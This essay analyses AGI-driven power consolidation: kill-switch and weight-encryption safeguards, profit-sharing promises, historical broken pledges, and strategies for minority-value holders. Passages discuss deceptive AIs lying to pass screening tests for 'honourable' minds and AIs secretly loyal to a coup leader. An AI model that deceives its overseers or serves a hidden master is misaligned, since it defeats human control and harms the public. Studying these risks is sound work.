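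The plan includes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all the data centres. The project would encrypt the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and split them among the founders. Nobody could decrypt the weights without the consent of two thirds of the founders.

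These safeguards are better than a promise alone because the partners keep leverage during the dangerous period. They would be much less useful if the AI, once running with American cooperation, could build new data centres without kill switches or copy itself elsewhere. Forethought published the plan as unfinished work that it doesn't currently intend to pursue, and MacAskill expects many of its details to be wrong.

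Companies could make a similar commitment about money. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI developers sign contracts to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In its example schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $10 trillion would owe about $1.8 trillion.

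A company that thinks enormous commercial profits are very unlikely gives up little by signing a clause to share them, and it may gain goodwill now. Courts could enforce the contract while governments were still stronger than the company. The clause is therefore a sensible way to share such profits. But a company that became the controller could ignore the courts, and well before then it could spend its income on expansion instead of declaring a profit.

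### Agents that keep their word

Some agents might keep a promise even when nobody could punish them for breaking it. *Honorable AI* describes a plan that depends on this. Humans would find an extremely trustworthy AI of roughly human ability that could safely make itself much smarter. They would ask it to stop all other attempts to build AGI for 1,000 years while interfering with people as little as possible. In return, the AI would get half the universe and leave the other half to humanity.

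The essay describes one kind of mind that would keep the bargain. Such a mind never lies, and it can make itself into an agent that will keep whatever promise it decides to make. If it prefers the deal to staying confined, it commits itself so that it can truthfully say yes, and it later does what it promised.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker shows how decision theory could lead to the same behaviour. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and can tell whether he would pay her once they reached town. She will rescue him only if he would. A traveller who considers only the effects of his actions would have no reason to pay once in town, so she leaves him behind. A traveller who follows the policy he would have wanted her to foresee pays her and survives.

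The hitchhiker benefits from honesty only because the driver can read his character. If B can't tell honest contenders from dishonest ones, an AI loses nothing by lying, and nearly every ambitious mind would say yes when offered half the universe. *Honorable AI* accepts this and says the promise is meant to make honourable minds treat humans well, while people have to screen out the others by different means.

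That screening would have to be very good. Suppose 1% of candidate AIs are honourable, and a test passes 90% of these and 5% of the rest. An AI that passes has only a 15% chance of being honourable. If it passes three independent tests of the same quality, the chance rises to 98%, which is enough even for a contender with linear values in the 90/10 example. But the tests might not be independent, because a deceiver that fools one might fool all three.

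According to the essay, some humans would keep such a promise, even to strange aliens, and it would be possible to identify one. The essay also suggests that most people probably wouldn't, and raises the concern that the trait might depend on having thought about unusual problems in decision theory. An AI would have to preserve the trait through an enormous increase in intelligence. Giving an AI this trait still seems easier than giving it the whole of human values, because keeping one's word is simpler and people with very different values can share the trait.

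### The Edict of Nantes

The history of France's Protestant minority, the Huguenots, shows what can happen to a promise as its recipients lose power. In decades of religious war, neither the Catholics nor the Huguenots had been able to destroy the other. In 1598, King Henry IV, a former Protestant who had converted to secure the throne, issued the Edict of Nantes. It let the Huguenots worship in specified places, hold public office and bring cases before special courts. Separate royal grants let them garrison dozens of fortified towns, partly at the Crown's expense.

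The Huguenots rebelled several times in the 1620s. Royal forces starved their main stronghold, La Rochelle, into surrender in 1628. The Peace of Alès took away their fortresses and military rights in 1629 but let them keep their freedom of worship.

That freedom lasted another 56 years, which is some evidence that a ruler can keep a promise no one can enforce. But the Crown still had reasons to keep its word. It was fighting the Catholic Habsburgs with help from Protestant allies abroad, and the Huguenots stayed largely loyal during a mid-century French civil war. As Louis XIV grew stronger, he closed churches, shut Protestants out of professions, and lodged soldiers in their homes to make them convert.

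In 1685, Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which Henry IV had declared perpetual and irrevocable. Louis claimed that most Huguenots had become Catholics and that the edict therefore no longer served any purpose. A world-controlling agency that pressed a minority to change its values could use the same argument to stop setting aside resources for it.

Perhaps 200,000 Huguenots fled, many to Protestant countries that welcomed them. People under a single world controller would have nowhere to go. The fortresses also show how difficult it is to guarantee a promise with leverage. They let the Huguenots resist, which gave the Crown a reason to attack. Without them, the Huguenots depended on each king's willingness to honour his predecessor's agreement.

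### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a company to raise money in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose stated purpose was to benefit all of humanity. Like the Windfall Clause, this was a promise to share enormous profits that did not yet exist.

OpenAI removed the cap before it could be tested against such a fortune. The company needed more capital, and investors made part of their funding conditional on a new structure. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board and received about 26% of the equity, along with a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

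Whether the nonprofit gained from the new arrangement depends on how much the company eventually pays out. Let *V* be that total, and let *K* be the most that all the capped investors could have received. If the nonprofit was last in line under the old rules, and we ignore its right to extra shares, it would have received *V* − *K*. It now receives 0.26*V*, which is more if *V* is less than about 1.35*K*. If *V* reached 100*K*, the nonprofit would have received 99% of the total under the old rules and would receive 26% under the new ones.

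OpenAI's restructuring improved the nonprofit's position in ordinary futures but weakened it in the extreme ones that had motivated the profit cap. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring and obtained concessions, so it was not simply a breach of contract. The nonprofit's 26% stake in a successful company may also be worth more than 99% of the profits above a cap that an underfunded company would never reach.

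It is nevertheless discouraging that the people who controlled OpenAI's promise changed it within seven years, while courts, regulators and competitors were still in place. The public, who were supposed to benefit, had no vote. Competition made the promise harder to keep, because rivals could offer investors unlimited returns. The promise would have been more likely to last if it had applied to every contender, or if changing it had required an outside party's approval.

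### Who was absent from the bargain

In 1494, Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly discovered lands outside Europe between them. It kept the peace between the two kingdoms fairly well, but the people who lived in those lands had no part in it. An agreement between contenders for control of the world could leave out nearly everyone in the same way.

*AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that if AI progress accelerates sharply, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. The project would decide its AI's goals, and the AI could soon give it overwhelming military and economic power. MacAskill and Hadshar would rather have a coalition of democratic countries in this position than a company or a single government. Countries outside the coalition would receive benefits and credible assurances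 that it would respect their sovereignty.

The founders in the Intelsat plan would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Together they have less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill admits that this is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way for several countries to share control. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* claims that its rival model, which relies on international investment in AI companies, would be more inclusive. That model would still give most to those with money to invest.

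MacAskill and Hadshar argue that including every country would add less than one might expect. Going from a dictator to a coalition of a hundred million people increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. Most beings that matter morally would be absent either way, because they are animals, digital minds or people who don't exist yet.

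The number of people who hold a value is a weak guide to whether a coalition includes it. When one person in a million holds some view, the nine founding countries have hundreds of its holders if they are spread evenly across the world, but none if they all live in India. Even hundreds of holders inside the coalition would have little influence, because governments negotiate for their own power and for their majorities. A bargain struck before consolidation benefits those who might otherwise have won or could have made winning harder, and most minorities could do neither.

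A government that doesn't know whether it will win has a selfish reason to support good treatment for losers. It has no such reason to protect chickens or digital minds, because it knows it won't become one. Those beings would benefit only if a contender already cared about them and used some of its leverage on their behalf.

An interim agreement could leave room for people who were absent at the start. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the members would settle permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then they would know far more and could consult advanced AI, but one party might have become dominant and have no reason to accept the same terms. Forethought's paper on early deals raises this danger for temporary agreements, and adds that both sides may race for a stronger position as the deadline approaches.

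The founders could avoid some of the conflict by settling early how to divide resources and deciding later how to use them. They could also reserve a share for claimants who appear later and instruct an AI trustee to find out what those claimants want. The beings this reserve was meant for could not propose it themselves, so someone else would have to do so while the contenders still needed one another.

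## What holders of correct minority values could still do

A minority with the correct values may not get what it wants from the controller, whether through doubt, sympathy, observers elsewhere or old promises. Its members would then have to influence the controller without any leverage over it. They could do more before power is consolidated, while other people still need their votes and cooperation.

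### Arguing with the controller

Persuasion could achieve more than anything else, because a controller that adopted the correct values would devote all its resources to them. But groups that won better treatment in the past usually combined arguments with protests, strikes and movement-building, as Forethought notes in *Convergence and Compromise*. Strikes would have no effect on a controller that doesn't need anyone's labour.

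For an argument to work on its own, the controller has to listen to it, accept it and then act on it. If each step has a 40% chance given the one before, the argument has about a 6% chance of working. The 40% is invented, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to expect much worse odds.

A ruler could ask his advisers how to carry out his worldview rather than whether it is mistaken, as many politicians do today. Even a ruler who heard every argument might not follow the best one. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe someone buying a birthday present for their partner. The buyer may suspect that years of ethical reflection would leave them unable to justify favouring their partner over a stranger, but most people would still buy the present. Some arguments may also be too long to explain, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to explaining to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE why online privacy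 matters.

The minority might do better with a demonstration. Forethought considers a view on which goodness is a property of experiences themselves, so that having a very good experience inclines a person to believe it is good. If that view is right, a human ruler could try the experience and judge for himself. But the best experiences may be possible only for minds so unlike his that he could not have them and remain the same person. An AI ruler that has no experiences could not try them at all.

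The minority should also ask for an open inquiry early, before the controller can tell whom it would favour. Forethought suggests that people are more willing to commit to a widely endorsed process of long reflection before they know what they would value after it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes the opposite danger, that decision-makers who expect moral arguments to change their minds might first commit their resources irreversibly to the original purpose.

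The minority could try to persuade the controller to give the minority's values a little weight. Raising that weight from zero to one in a million may be enough for the controller to grant a request that it can satisfy with very little loss.

### Asking for what the controller values least

The controller makes a grant when *wB* is greater than *C*, so a minority that can't raise *w* much should look for requests with a small *C*. Some requests have a small *C* because the minority and the controller have different tastes. A controller that wants rocky planets with mild climates can spare star systems that have none, and one attached to the solar system can spare distant galaxies.

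An impatient controller might give up even more. Suppose the controller discounts the future by 1% a year, while the minority cares equally about all times. To the controller, resources that become available in 10,000 years are worth about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times as much as the same resources today. Giving the minority's benefit, as the minority measures it, a weight of 10⁻⁴⁰ is then enough for the controller to promise the minority everything that becomes available after that date.

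Once the 10,000 years have passed, though, he will value those resources as highly as he now values today's resources, and will want to keep them. The minority therefore needs him to bind his later self at the start, perhaps by sending out probes whose AI systems will hand over each galaxy on arrival.

The minority gains from asking for risky galaxies only if the controller dislikes risk more than the minority does. A remote galaxy, for example, may already belong to aliens. If the chance of this is 90%, the galaxy's expected value falls by nine tenths for both a linear controller and a linear minority, so asking for it instead of a safer galaxy leaves the ratio of *B* to *C* unchanged.

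The controller may also be as patient as the minority. Forethought notes that patient people save more and so tend to own a growing share of wealth, although the major decisions may come too soon for this to matter. A patient controller with linear values wants to use distant galaxies and the far future for the same reasons as a linear minority. It has no unwanted territory to give away, so the minority has to suggest a different use for the territory the controller keeps.

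### Hybrid goods

A hybrid good is a use of resources that scores highly on two value systems. In an example from Forethought, some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom. They might agree to create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

Adopting a hybrid of the controller's values and a minority's is usually a form of moral trade, and a minority without leverage has nothing to exchange. But a controller that gives the minority's values some weight might still adopt one.

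Suppose the controller has linear values and currently achieves its maximum of 1, while the minority achieves 0. Converting everything to a hybrid would lose the controller a fraction *ε* of its value and give the minority a fraction *b* of its own maximum. The controller's weighted total is 1 − *w* without the hybrid and

(1 − *w*)(1 − *ε*) + *wb*

with it. The second total is larger when *wb* > (1 − *w*)*ε*, which is the same as

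*w*/(1 − *w*) > *ε*/*b*

| What the controller loses (*ε*) | What the minority gains (*b*) | Weight the minority needs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 36% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% |
| One millionth | 90% | About 1.1 millionths |

In the first row, the controller hands over all its territory, and the threshold is one half, as in the earlier allocation model. With a good enough hybrid, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and the minority gets 90% of what it could have achieved by owning the universe. No other use of such a small weight does nearly as much for linear values.

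A linear controller should adopt a given hybrid everywhere or nowhere, because converting only part of its resources doesn't change the ratio of the minority's gain to the controller's loss. If it converts a tenth of them, both the gain and the loss are a tenth of what they would be if it converted everything.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* is less favorable to hybrids, because two parties who each own half of everything can at most double their value by producing one. This limit matters less to a minority that starts with nothing. A more serious problem is that many minorities may want hybrids at once. If adapting the design for each minority reduces its remaining value to the controller by 1%, a hundred adaptations reduce it by 63%. Forethought doubts that one good could be nearly the best option under a hundred value systems.

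### Whether linear values are compatible

MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that two linear views would often have a good hybrid, even with no other parties to satisfy. They expect each view's most efficient use of resources to be very specific, so a compromise would achieve little by either view's standards.

People with different values agree about many things today because health and wealth help with almost any goal. Someone who cares about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfied preferences both want to cure diseases. With far better technology, the person who cares about pleasure might design lives of undifferentiated bliss, in which hardly any preferences remain to satisfy. Minds designed for bliss might likewise lack wisdom. If making a blissful mind wise took half of its computing power, the controller would lose half of what it values, and the minority would need a weight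 of 36%.

Similar values do not necessarily make compromise easier. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because a temple that honours only Annie's god cannot also honour Bob's.

Small adjustments may work where a complete hybrid doesn't. If the controller has already found the best design by its own standards, a slight change to that design may lose it almost nothing. Suppose a change of size *δ* loses the controller *δ*² and gains the minority *δ*. The controller then chooses the change that maximizes *wδ* − (1 − *w*)*δ*², which is

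*δ* = *w*/(2(1 − *w*))

A minority with a weight of 1% achieves about 0.5% of its maximum, and one with a weight of one in a million achieves half a millionth, which is equivalent to owning 10,000 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. A linear controller would give the minority no galaxies at either weight.

But this assumes that a slight change produces a slight benefit. If the minority values only one exact kind of experience, a mind that falls just short of it may be worthless to the minority, and the first small changes gain nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts are strongest in this case. They give no estimate of how often linear views are compatible, and nobody can test this until people know much more about minds. A superintelligent controller could search for hybrids far better than the minority could, but the minority can help by stating precisely what it values, including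 which substitutes it would accept.

### Why threats don't help

A consolidated controller has nothing to fear from a minority, so the minority can't threaten it. A partial exception is a controller that cares about the minority's members, who could then threaten to harm themselves, as hunger strikers do. Even then, the controller doesn't have to give in if it can prevent the self-harm.

If some groups regained the ability to make threats, the result could be terrible for everyone. Forethought considers a future in which people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats. If the worst uses of resources are as bad as the best are good, the future loses only two percentage points of its value, one because those resources do no good and another because they do harm. If harms count 100 times as much as goods, the other 99% of resources produces 99 units of good and the threats produce 100 units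 of harm, so the future is worse than nothing.

People with correct values may also be less willing to make threats, and would then lose resources to those who are more willing. They would probably be better off under rules that prevent threats altogether. But Forethought notes that current laws against blackmail and extortion still allow some threats that destroy value, and that it may be very hard to draw the line objectively.

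### Minorities that want less suffering

Some people care much more about preventing suffering than about creating anything good. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* estimates a roughly 70% chance that human colonization of space would cause more suffering than it reduces. This figure is one writer's rough judgment, and it ignores happiness and the effects of compromise. One reason given is that advanced AI systems might run huge numbers of subroutines similar enough to the pain processes in our brains that they suffer. The systems' owners might use them anyway because they were profitable.

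Territory does little for a minority that wants to prevent suffering. If suffering is spread evenly, a minority that receives a billionth of all resources and keeps that share free of suffering prevents a billionth of the total. It would achieve far more if the controller changed how it used the remaining resources.

The condition for hybrid goods applies here too, with *b* as the share of suffering that the change prevents. If replacing painful subroutines with painless ones reduces the controller's efficiency by one part in a million and prevents 90% of the suffering, a minority weight of about one in a million is enough. If pain is a useful training signal and removing it reduces efficiency by 5%, the minority needs a weight of about 5%.

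Some of these people also think there is a limit to how good the future can be but none to how bad it can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* calculates that if common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit, filling every reachable star system with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Someone with this view should care above all about preventing the controller from ever becoming cruel.

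| Minority | Best request to a linear controller | Weight needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable, half satisfied by one solar system | A small territory | About 10⁻¹⁸ | 99% of its maximum |
| Linear | A hybrid that loses the controller one millionth | About 10⁻⁶ | 90% of its maximum |
| Suffering-focused | A restriction that loses the controller one millionth | About 10⁻⁶ | 90% of suffering prevented |

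Restraint is harder to get when the controller values what the minority wants to stop. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* imagined one person who regards the natural world as a hell of suffering and another who thinks life in an environment managed by AI would be a kind of torture. The author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about totals, so distant galaxies would matter far more to them than the Earth. This answer is reasonable if the controller wants wilderness only on Earth, but a controller that wanted to fill the galaxies with wilderness would lose most of what it valued by agreeing to restraint.

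### Spreading power before consolidation

People with minority values can also try to stop any single agency from gaining so much power. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill says advanced AI could help a small group stage a coup. AI systems might be loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, or a few people might have sole access to the most capable ones. He suggests safeguards such as training AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and obtaining military AI from several providers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he lists attempts to seize power among the rare situations where an AI's character matters most.

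Suppose one person in 1,000 has the correct values. If a random person becomes dictator, those values have a 0.1% chance of getting everything. If 10,000 random people divide power equally, the chance that at least one of them has the correct values is above 99.99%, but the expected share for those values is still 0.1%. Dividing power is therefore far better for satiable values, but no better for linear values unless the people who share power can trade or cooperate.

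Forethought argues that cooperation could make an enormous difference when people share some goals. In one of its examples, people can spend money on basic needs, on simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or on a shared good that everyone values. Each person values a dollar spent on their own copies 5 billion times as much as one spent on the shared good, and total wealth is $100 trillion.

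| Who decides | Basic needs | Simulated copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people who all contribute | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

If everyone agrees to contribute equally, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into the shared good, which is worth twice as much to that person as another dollar spent on copies. A dictator has nobody to match his contributions, except perhaps distant civilisations whose decisions correlate with his.

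Everyone would prefer to let others pay for shared goods, so Forethought favours a government that can tax people for the goods they vote for. Forethought also tried other assumptions about what people want. If people always spend a fixed fraction of their money on shared goods, as many seem to do today, cooperation makes no difference. If their private wants are easily satisfied, a dictator may spend more on shared goods than a large population would.

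Cooperation helps correct values only if many people care about them at least slightly. Coalitions may also form around narrower goals. A nationalist who values a dollar of national benefit 100 times as much as a dollar of the universal good gains more by cooperating with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. Forethought also warns that groups able to cooperate may attract more threats. This gives suffering-focused people a further reason for caution, because they would bear the harm if someone carried out a threat and would gain less from the extra goods.

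One argument for putting a single agency in charge starts from MacAskill's suggestion that the value of the future may be the product of how well humanity handles several separate problems. Suppose there are ten problems, and failing at any of them ruins the outcome. If ten independent groups, each handling one problem, have a 50% chance of success, they all succeed only about once in 1,000 times. A single decision-maker with a 40% chance of getting everything right and a 60% chance of getting everything wrong would do much better, despite being less reliable on each problem. This advantage depends on the decision-maker succeeding or failing at all the problems together, but real rulers often do well in one area and badly in another.

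A world government might also prevent extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of one that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but reduce the value of the future by 5%. Compared with a future that has neither the risk nor the government, the expected value is 99% without the government and 95% with it, so the government isn't worth having. If the risk were 10%, the expected value without the government would be only 90%, and the government would be worth having.

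### Keeping decisions open

People who can't prevent power from concentrating may still be able to delay the decisions that would make it permanent. Space matters most here because the first country or company to capture much of the Sun's energy could outgrow all its rivals without a war. MacAskill suggests that new space treaties include a clause requiring international agreement for claims beyond the solar system. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now because governments expect settlement on that scale to be very far away.

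New laws could also expire unless legislators renewed them. Thomas Jefferson proposed this in a letter to James Madison, arguing that every constitution and law naturally lapses after 19 years. Expiry seems especially sensible for rules on space resources or the rights of AIs, which people have barely begun to think about. But a controller that emerged before the renewal date could refuse to hold the vote, so these measures help only if combined with limits on power.

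MacAskill would also like to slow the period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, to give institutions time to react. Each country has a reason to go faster if it expects its rivals to do so. But he sees some hope because an economy doubling every six months would threaten current leaders.

### Whether to seek power personally

Someone convinced that their values are correct and that others will never come to share them might conclude that they should try to become the controller. Forethought gives a numerical argument against this.

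Suppose first that people never converge on the same values, and that one person has a billionth of all power. The future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if that person had all the power. This fraction is larger than their share of power because they might influence a major decision or make trades. If they spend their life seeking power and increase their share a hundredfold, they raise the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of that maximum.

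Now suppose that humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge under good conditions. Suppose also that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would achieve 10% of the possible value if it did. The expected value is then 8%. Raising the chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points adds 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶, as much as a successful lifetime of seeking power in the first case. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a person working on these problems could do better than this.

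Much of the argument depends on this last claim, which they offer as a judgment. If 10,000 people together raised the value achieved after survival by one percentage point, each would contribute one part in a million on average. Multiplied by the 80% chance of survival, this is 8 × 10⁻⁷, slightly less than the gain from seeking power. But few people work on these problems now, so one more person might contribute more than that average. The comparison also assumes that an attempt to gain power succeeds. If only one in ten attempts did, the gain would fall to about 10⁻⁷.

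The result also depends on how likely convergence is. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of no convergence and a 10% chance of broad convergence would need to do nine times as much good in the second case for it to matter as much as the first. MacAskill has a second reason to focus on broad convergence, because he expects his own values would be larger in scale in that case. He and Moorhouse call this reason much more debatable, and people whose values are linear whether or not others agree with them need not accept it.

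The argument fails for people who are already very powerful, as Forethought admits in a footnote. If the head of a leading AI project could raise their chance of controlling the world from 10% to 11%, they would gain 10⁻² in the case without convergence, 10,000 times as much as the person in the example. So the calculation gives the people most likely to become the controller no reason for restraint.

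MacAskill's other objections to seeking power also apply to people with correct minority values. People who want power may misjudge how they would use it, and their rivals are often just as confident of being right. If a contender takes a percentage point from rivals who are equally likely to have the correct values, the share held by people with those values stays the same on average. He also thinks people usually achieve more by pursuing aims that others share than by fighting over who gets more.

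MacAskill accepts some kinds of influence, and abolitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage spent decades building up their own. He favours methods that work better when an unpopular view is right, such as arguing for it in public.
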